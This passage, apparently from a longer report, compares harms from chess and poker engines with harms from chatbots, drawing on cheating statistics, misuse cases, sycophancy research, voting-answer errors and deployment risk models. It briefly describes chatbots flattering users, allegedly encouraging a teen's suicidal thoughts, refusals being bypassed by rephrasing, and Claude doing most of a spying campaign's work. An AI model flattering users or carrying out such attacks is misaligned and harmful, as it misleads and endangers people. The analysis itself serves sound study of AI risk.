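Chess.com has published real figures that show the same problem. Titled Tuesday is its weekly online event for players with official titles, who compete for prize money in games that give each player only a few minutes. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* used a statistical model to find players who had done better than expected at least once in a year. There were 674 of them, and Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6%, or about 24, for cheating in the event. It closed the accounts of 0.7% of the other 3,666 players, or about 26. Overperformers were therefore about five times as likely to have their accounts closed, but some 650 of them kept their accounts, and about half of the closed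 accounts belonged to players who had never overperformed. Some of the 650 may have cheated without getting caught, but overperformance alone would still be a very poor way to identify cheats.

### How much cheating Chess.com finds

In January 2026, Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *Fair Play Update* (2026). That was 0.52% of active users, up from 0.48% in December. Players filed over 1.2 million reports, about eight for each closure. The *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March reports 130,000 closures.

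| Month | Accounts closed | Titled players among them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | nearly 125,000 | 24 |
| October 2025 | 105,232 | 18 |
| November 2025 | 126,000 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 130,000 | 18 |

These figures count account closures, so they leave out undetected cheats and include any honest players whose accounts the company closed by mistake. In the first three months of 2025, Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. The low rate may mean that the company makes few mistakes, but it judges its own decisions, and an honest player has no obvious way to prove that a good move was their own.

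When someone cheats with an engine, the victim usually loses only a game and some rating points, which Chess.com can give back. *Speed Chess Championship Continues As 2026 Approaches* reports that the site refunded 36.9 million points in October 2025. The harm is greater when money or a career depends on the game.

### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating at a physical board. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

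Chess.com concluded that a chess grandmaster had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, including some in events with prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. The company banned him from its site and from a $1 million tournament. It found no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated in over-the-board games.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com lifted the ban but stood by its findings about the online games. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated at the Sinquefield Cup and agreed to play him again.

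### Kramnik's accusations against Naroditsky

Starting in 2023, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, published statistics and comments about players whose online results he found suspicious. He often named Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster known for his teaching videos and livestreams. Naroditsky denied cheating.

FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine Kramnik's claims. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Another expert, the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal. A player who wins 90% of their games has less than a 1% chance of winning the next 45 in a row, but can expect about nine such runs over 10,000 games. Kramnik objected that he studies "overperforming" rather than winning streaks, but anyone who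 searches thousands of games for unusual runs of either kind will find some.

Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. He died of an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose, according to a toxicology report described in ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026). In his last livestream, he talked about the lasting effect of the accusations and said he felt that people assumed the worst whenever he played well. No one has established a link between the accusations and his death. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death in its complaint "without implying causation", and Kramnik denies any link.

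In *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the three members of FIDE's ethics chamber unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of six other violations, including reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, and cleared him of three. The chamber banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

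Kramnik argued that he had published accurate data and asked for investigations without accusing anyone. The majority replied that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious performances can amount to an accusation, even without the word "cheat". The chamber's chairperson dissented on this charge, partly because publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation and partly because other leading players had voiced similar concerns. Kramnik had never fully disclosed his method, so the chamber did not declare it wrong. But it noted that nobody responsible for the established detection systems publishes figures about named individuals, because the risk to a player's career is too great. This objection applies even to a good method, as the Titled Tuesday figures show.

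The decision also records harm to other players, including the Czech grandmaster David Navara, who had described panic attacks and suicidal thoughts after posts by Kramnik that he took as accusations. Kramnik denies accusing Navara and rejects responsibility for his distress. He has appealed against the ban and is seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE. RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reported that the Court of Arbitration for Sport had set a hearing for 4 December 2026.

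Engines contribute to these accusations even if none of the accused players used one. Before engines were stronger than grandmasters, a surprisingly good result was rarely a reason to suspect a player. Now anyone with a phone could have produced that result, and an honest player can't easily show that they played without an engine.

### Poker bots

In online poker, a hidden engine takes money directly from the other players. A poker bot reads the cards and bets from the screen, and its output is even smaller than a chess engine's: fold, call, or raise by some amount. It needs no human at the table, so one operator can run many copies.

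A poker bot with only a small advantage can make a lot of money. Suppose it wins an average of $10 per 100 hands. At four tables with 75 hands an hour each, it earns $30 an hour, or $300 in a ten-hour day. Fifty such accounts would take $15,000 a day from opponents who believed they were playing against people. Real operators face detection and run out of weak opponents, but the sums can still be large. In 2019, the site partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts and returned about $735,000 to players. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, a 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, traced one international bot business to a group of students in the Siberian city of Omsk.

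Researchers also recognized this risk. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, withheld its code. A poker bot contains as little information about the world as AlphaZero does, but it is more harmful because poker hands transfer money between players, whereas most chess games affect only ratings.

### Skill, careers and culture

Engines can also harm people when everyone follows the rules and the engine works as intended. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired in November 2019 at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent nobody could beat. He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association over membership fees, so AI was probably not his only reason for retiring, but it was the one he stressed.

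Professional Go players as a group got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. Decision quality had changed little for decades, then rose clearly once superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more novel moves (moves absent from earlier games), and these were better than novel moves had been before.

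The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but the timing makes another explanation unlikely. A more serious limitation is that a program also judged the quality of the moves, so some of the improvement may be imitation. The players still had to find these moves at the board without help, so they did gain skill. This gain is consistent with Lee's complaint, because a player can improve and still find less meaning in being the best.

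Engines have changed how chess professionals prepare. According to Jacobs in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following engine-checked lines that lead to equality. Draws have become more common at the top. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship were draws, so faster games decided the title. Some players now choose slightly inferior moves to reach positions their opponents haven't studied. Carlsen promotes freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting position and makes most memorised openings useless.

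Players can memorise more of an engine's moves than they understand. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who called the gap between memorisation and understanding "terrible". Players repeat an engine's moves and then make mistakes soon after the opponent leaves the expected line. Anicker also cites a study that found elite players had become slightly less precise in recent years. He suspects they are deliberately avoiding well-analysed lines, in which case the drop in precision is a poor measure of their skill.

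Anicker, a sociologist, followed professional chess online and analysed transcripts of 271 hours of commentary on 11 top events between 2013 and 2024. He found that humans had lost nearly all authority over what counts as a good move. Rival schools of chess once argued about principles, but today every professional consults the same few engines. Players now measure their games by "accuracy", meaning how closely their moves match the engine's. When commentators praise a move the engine rates poorly, they add that it is good "practically speaking". At the 2013 world championship, commentators worked without an engine and said they wanted to give a human view, although viewers with a computer could refute them at once. From 2014, broadcasts showed the engine's evaluation bar, and commentators began to base their judgements on it.

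Engines have also helped some people. Young players no longer need years of access to experienced teachers, and grandmasters are getting younger. Weaker players can earn a living as commentators because the engine supplies the analysis, and some elite players earn more from streaming than from tournaments. Engines mainly harmed people whose standing came from knowledge that anyone can now get from an engine for free.

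### Whether chess has contained the harm

Defenders of engines can point to Anicker's report of growing audiences, more tournaments and larger prize funds, which he credits to digital platforms and livelier broadcasts as well as engines. Freethought Blogs' *Chess, AI and Lessons About Societal Impact* concludes from chess that powerful AI need not kill a field, and argues that the game survived because it adopted and enforced strict rules.

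The growth is real, but it is weak evidence about other fields. People watch chess to see humans struggle, so a stronger machine doesn't replace the players, whereas a company that pays for translations usually wants the text and doesn't care whether a person produced it. Anicker himself calls chess a fortunate case. A larger audience also doesn't help players wrongly accused of cheating.

People do most of this harm. Players choose to cheat with Stockfish, and Kramnik chose to write his posts. But people are also responsible when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters or a pupil uses one for homework. Anyone who counts such misuse as a risk of chatbots therefore has to count cheating as a risk of engines. Lee Sedol's case is an exception, because nobody did anything wrong in it.

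The case for rules is stronger. In September 2025 Chess.com made its monitoring software, Proctor, compulsory in Titled Tuesday, a weekly event with over 400 players, and in a smaller event (*Fair Play Update*, 2025). Two months later, the company reported significantly less cheating in prize events (*Fair Play Update*, 2025). Most of the titled players it caught that month had cheated in ordinary games. The company was assessing its own product and did not give a rate of cheating, but the result is plausible because using an engine is harder under observation.

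Total closures did not fall, however. They averaged about 105,000 a month in early 2025 and were higher in most later months with published figures. Sites may have more users or better detection, so this doesn't prove that cheating is spreading, but it does suggest that Proctor protects only the games it monitors. Monitoring every casual game would be expensive, and few people would accept a camera for a five-minute game with nothing at stake.

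Mistaken enforcement also harms innocent players. Chess.com used to handle most cases against titled players privately. Under the policy in *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process*, it now publicly marks the accounts of those it finds cheating in prize events, or in casual games after a second chance. This should deter cheating, but it also makes a false positive far more damaging.

Chess has unusual advantages in containing this harm. The rules define cheating clearly, every move leaves a record, and FIDE and a few large sites can ban people from most serious play. Online poker sites also keep records, but players are often anonymous, the sites are based in many countries, and those that take a share of each pot earn money from bots too.

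## Harm that comes from a chatbot's breadth

Chess organisers can write clear rules against engines because an engine has only one use. A chatbot has as many uses as people can think of, and this breadth leads to harm in three ways that a game engine's moves do not. Users can choose a harmful task, they can trust the chatbot too much or grow attached to it, and its mistakes and its help extend to every subject they ask about.

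Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divide the report's three categories into eight risks:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Fraud and other crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output, loss of control |
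| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, effects on human autonomy |

Their evidence predates December 2025 and covers image and voice generators as well as chatbots. It includes real cases of fraud and hacking but none of loss of control, which they judged was still beyond AI systems' abilities.

### The user chooses the task

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but many harmful requests look harmless. A shop or a thief could request a letter that asks a customer to confirm a payment, and the chatbot receives only the text. Users can also get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps.

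In fraud, a chatbot mainly adds cheap labour. Suppose one personalised letter in 1,000 brings in $500, an average of 50 cents per letter. An accomplice who needs 15 minutes to write each one earns $2 an hour, which is hardly worth the risk. A chatbot that writes a letter for one cent leaves a profit of 49 cents. A search engine could supply a template but wouldn't adapt it to each victim. The example leaves out the costs of getting past spam filters and moving the money, which a chatbot reduces much less.

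The letters can be convincing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation. Criminals have also used cloned voices and faked video, which come from other kinds of generator, to get executives to transfer millions. Nobody has reliable figures on the total damage from AI fraud, partly because victims are embarrassed to report it.

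More detail is available about propaganda because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on the campaigns it finds. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the organisation published. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But such fakes were a minority of the work, according to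 NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Their greatest success relied on impersonation, an old trick. By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. After a Polish news report about one such event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across.

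The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which drew few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have found it much harder to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

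ChatGPT did the work of a fluent human accomplice here, which a search engine cannot do. But using ChatGPT leaves records with OpenAI, and the Russians' reports helped to expose them. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI has an interest in saying so and sees only activity on its own service, but the low engagement with the comments supports its conclusion.

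Experiments also suggest that AI-written propaganda is cheaper rather than more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues list several that measured how far people changed their views, in percentage points, and three of these included a comparison with humans:

| Experiment | Participants | Change with AI | Change with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Reading about policy issues | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
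| Discussing trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

AI had a clear advantage only in conversation. David Rand, a Cornell University researcher who studies political persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots persuade because they come up with factual claims and explain them clearly. Breadth helps because a chatbot has an answer to almost any objection. But a propagandist first has to get people to talk to the chatbot.

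A chatbot can help a hacker much more than a search engine can. A search engine can find a description of a known flaw, but a model with tools can look for unknown flaws in a program, write code to exploit them, run it and try again when it fails. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted.

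Criminals and state-backed groups already use these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that attackers had used Claude for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. People made only the critical decisions. AI's effect on the total number of attacks is less clear. One security firm counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than a year earlier, but Bengio and colleagues consider AI a secondary cause of such increases. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

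Researchers have tried to measure how much more a chatbot helps people make biological and chemical weapons than a search engine does. In an uplift study, one group has a chatbot and another has only the internet, and both attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Early studies, often with few participants, found little or no effect. A more recent one found that a model without its usual safeguards helped substantially. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems in virology experiments.

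In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The report describes no biological or chemical attack that a chatbot made possible.

### Whether fears of misuse have outrun the evidence

Sceptics point out that many of these fears rest on tests. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) found 13 categories of large-scale risk in 86 academic papers, but deliberately did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. The length of their list is therefore weak evidence that any one of these harms will happen.

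In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that tests measure what is easy to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is little evidence of whether it could practise law. They also compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, whereas a car's mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers had to go slowly.

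The same reasoning suggests that a model can be excellent at answering virology questions without enabling a novice to do the work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the overall result is much less alarming than o3's score against the experts.

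The usual reply is that models have improved since these studies. Even Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best models in 2019 could complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a person a few seconds. In 2025 they could do the same for tasks that would take 2.5 hours, and this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would pass ten hours by late 2026.

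This reply is most convincing for hacking. A model can attack a copy of a program repeatedly and get immediate feedback on whether each attack worked, so its situation is closer to AlphaZero's than to a self-driving car's. The sceptics have the better case on propaganda. In one study of 17 models, a tenfold increase in training computation made a model only about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive, and better writing does not by itself bring more readers.

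The risk from biological weapons is harder to judge. A better model can make up for a novice's lack of knowledge but can't supply equipment or controlled materials. But a single successful attack could kill a great many people, so waiting for documented harm before taking precautions would be reckless.

### Trust and attachment

Unlike game engines, chatbots reply in friendly language at any hour, and some keep notes on earlier conversations. A search engine mostly directs people to what others have written, and a human friend gets tired, disagrees or calls a parent when something seems wrong. Companies also sell AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional conversation, and some have tens of millions of users.

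Character.AI let users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the lawsuits. The news site Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

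In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The deaths and the conversations are documented, but the connection between them is much harder to establish. Neither a settlement nor a bankruptcy shows whether a chatbot caused a death. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, though some research suggests chatbots can reinforce delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

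OpenAI's figures give some idea of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT. In October 2025, the company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people in the first group and just over a million in each of the other two.

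These estimates have the same weakness as tests for cheating at chess, because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, about 350,000 of the 490,000 would be mistakes. The method would also miss people who hide their distress. Even a perfect count would not show how much of the distress ChatGPT had caused, since people may turn to a chatbot because they already feel unwell.

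Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that these chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. Chatbots designed for mental health care have led to small to moderate improvements in depression.

Flattery is a more specific problem that can arise from training. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 55% of the time. Under the formula that turns ratings into scores, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot toward flattery, whether the question is about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend.

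*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Training a chatbot on users' approval may therefore make it more popular but worse at giving advice. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't show how many real friendships suffer.

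### Wrong answers about voting

A chess engine's mistake loses someone a game, whereas a chatbot can be wrong about anything, including when and how to vote. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections, using questions taken from common Google searches. In October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

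Error rates on voting questions differed widely between chatbots. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The other four services averaged about 7%, assuming that each service answered the same number of questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The services also refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

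Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on Claude's website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

Other tests give quite different error rates. In a May 2026 study of four chatbots, the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. The two groups asked different questions and judged the answers by different standards, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

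A search engine can also lead voters to outdated pages, but it shows where each page comes from, so they can choose the official one. A chatbot blends its sources into one confident answer. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that accuracy was improving but that the answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Search engines are also becoming harder to distinguish from chatbots, since two of the seven services in the October test are AI features of Google Search.

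Some of this harm is easy to fix. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT would show Americans voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when they ask for it. But a company has to build such fixes one subject at a time, and a chatbot answers questions on far more subjects than anyone will check.

The errors are documented, but the harm to voters is still an inference, since none of these tests counted how many people missed a deadline because of a chatbot. That number could be large, because about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users look up information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cites.

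### Schoolwork and jobs

A chatbot's help can do harm even when its answers are right. Pupils could already copy an essay from a website or pay someone to write it, but a teacher could often find the copied text with a search engine, and a ghostwriter costs money. A chatbot writes a new essay on any subject for free. In a 2024 Pew survey, 26% of American teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, double the share a year earlier. That figure includes those who asked it to explain something, so not all of them were cheating.

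*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints rather than answers. They did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had never had a chatbot. The harm therefore came from getting the answers, and designing the chatbot to give hints largely prevented it.

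Narrow programs can weaken skills too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had used AI for several months to help find tumours. When they worked without it, their detection rate was about six percentage points lower than before they started using it. A chatbot's breadth makes the problem larger, because a pupil can hand over essays, mathematics and French to it.

Evidence up to late 2025 shows that AI has harmed the employment of particular groups rather than of workers as a whole. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect of AI on overall employment. But four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one freelance platform had 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Several studies found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while their older colleagues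 kept their jobs.

AI may not have caused all of this, since employers also hire fewer beginners when the economy is weak. The writers' losses are better evidence of AI's effect because they followed soon after ChatGPT's release and affected work it can do. A search engine helps a writer with research, but a chatbot can produce the finished text, and it doesn't need a wage as a human assistant does. A client may therefore not need the writer.

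Narayanan and Kapoor expect larger effects to take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology pays off. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, although this counts people rather than hours.

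Breadth could also make it harder for people to recover from losing their jobs. A chess coach who loses pupils to an engine can teach another subject or write for a living. But a writer who loses work to a chatbot and turns to translation or customer service may find that the same chatbot does that work too. Economists disagree about how serious this projected harm will be. Those who expect widespread unemployment assume that AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. Others think that some tasks will remain for humans, or that new ones will appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation.

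## Who can use a system and what it is connected to

A chatbot can take work from a writer or mislead a voter only if somebody uses it. The same model might serve hundreds of millions of people through a public website, or a few hundred employees of one company. These deployments differ in scope, which covers who can use the model, how many people can use it, what they can use it for, and what it can act on.

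### Multiplying out the harm

A rough estimate of the harm a system does in a year is the product of five numbers:

expected harm = U × R × p × S × A

U is the number of users, and R is the number of requests each user makes in a year. The variable p is the share of requests that cause harm, and S is the average severity of that harm, measured here in dollars. A is the share of the harm that would not have happened without the system. If a fraudster would have written an equally good letter by hand, A is 0 for that letter.

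All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Free chess engine | Public chatbot | Same chatbot in one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (U) | 10 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Requests per user per year (R) | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that cause harm (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Severity (S) | $1 | $500 | $500 |
| What the system adds (A) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $100 million | $100 |

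The engine has the highest share of harmful requests because cheating is easy, but most of them only make an opponent lose a casual game. A harmful answer from the chatbot does 500 times as much harm. Some of that harm would have happened anyway, so A is lower.

The firm's chatbot runs the same model as the public service, but its expected harm is a million times smaller. A factor of 100,000 comes from having fewer users. The other factor of ten comes from a lower p, because employees mostly ask about their work and the employer knows who they are. The chatbot's expected harm is also far lower than the chess engine's, although the chatbot is much more general.

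Now suppose the firm lets the chatbot pay invoices. A mistake then costs $50,000 instead of $500. Because nobody checks each payment, one request in 100,000 causes harm instead of one in a million. Expected harm rises from $100 to $100,000 a year, even though the model and its thousand users haven't changed.

Whoever deploys a system sets U by deciding who gets access, and can also cap R. In 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to a few turns. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the chatbot had behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected. Ways to lower p include screening users, monitoring their requests, training the model to refuse, and requiring a person to approve each payment. Capping the size of payments lowers S. The deployer has little control over A, because it depends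 on what else people could have used.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the damage from deliberate attacks in a similar way, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They do this both for attackers with little or no AI and for attackers who use it, and the difference between the two results takes the place of A. Small gains in each factor can have a large combined effect. If AI raised all four by half, the yearly damage would be about five times as large, since 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1.

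Their organisation, SaferAI, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and all four factors contributed to the increase. A company that only limited the number of users would therefore leave much of the risk unaddressed. The results are tentative because they rely largely on estimates rather than counts of real attacks.

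A widely used system can also fail many times a year even if it rarely fails on any one request. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. If the public chatbot in the example failed once per billion requests, it would still fail 100 times a year.

One weakness of the product is that an average severity hides disasters. Suppose one request in a trillion leads to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The public chatbot receives 100 billion requests a year, so it would contribute to one such disaster per decade. With A still at 0.2, this adds $2 billion a year, twenty times the ordinary harm in the table. Nobody can measure a rate of one in a trillion, so the total depends mostly on a guess. Narrowness does reduce risk here, because it limits S. Even the worst misuse of a chess move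 would lose someone a prize or a career, so a chess engine has no comparable term.

The other weakness is that some harms, such as translators losing work to chatbots, don't come from any single request. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers slow, cumulative effects such as labour market disruption.

### How developers release engines and chatbots

| System | Who can run it | Can the developer see how people use it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
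|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Leela and Stockfish | Anyone | No | No |
| Chatbot offered as a service | The company, for its account holders | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | No |

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's networks, but withholding them probably prevented very little harm. The chess engine Stockfish was already free and far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero would have given cheats almost no extra help. The decision to withhold the code of the poker program Pluribus is easier to defend, because strong poker programs were much harder to get.

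Leela and Stockfish are about as widely available as software can be. They require no account, have no age limit, and were not trained to refuse cheats. Chess.com had about 29 million active users in January 2026, judging by its figures on account closures, and all of them could download Stockfish for free. The engines' availability has led to lost games, stolen prize money and accusations that seriously harmed a few people. Yet free chess engines are not among the most dangerous AI systems, so reach alone does not make a system dangerous.

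Companies run most leading chatbots on their own computers and offer them as a service, so they can read requests and ban users, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian propagandists. Other models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, have open weights, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can run these models without leaving records with the developer, and can train them further to remove their refusals. A developer who discovers a problem can publish a better version but can't recall the old copies.

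Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the strength of the case against open weights depends on the kind of misuse. They want to compare each release with what people can already do using existing models and other technology, which is the question in A. By this measure, they found that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The first finding may be out of date, since it came well before the 2025 spying campaign that Claude largely carried out.

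They also acknowledge that closed services have an advantage, because it is much easier to recognise a malicious user from hundreds of past requests than from one. In 2024 there was little public evidence of how well this worked. OpenAI's reports on propaganda have since provided some, but they cannot show how many propaganda operators the company missed.

### Risk that depends on context

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two approaches to safety. Safety engineers usually take the downstream approach and assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study the largest language models mostly take the upstream approach and ask what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

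In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences where the attack arrives, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email is ordinary, like the thief's letter about a payment, and the model never receives the malicious attachment. A model that refused to write every such email would also refuse to write honest ones.

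The argument applies equally to chess engines. Stockfish receives the same input whether a player is studying at home or cheating with a phone at a tournament, so its developers could not make it refuse only cheaters. FIDE and Chess.com therefore have to police cheating themselves, with phone bans, monitoring software and statistical tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model never to produce them. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with several of their points but objects to any blanket rule, because some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say in their later essay that model training reduces harmful output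 and hinders casual attackers.

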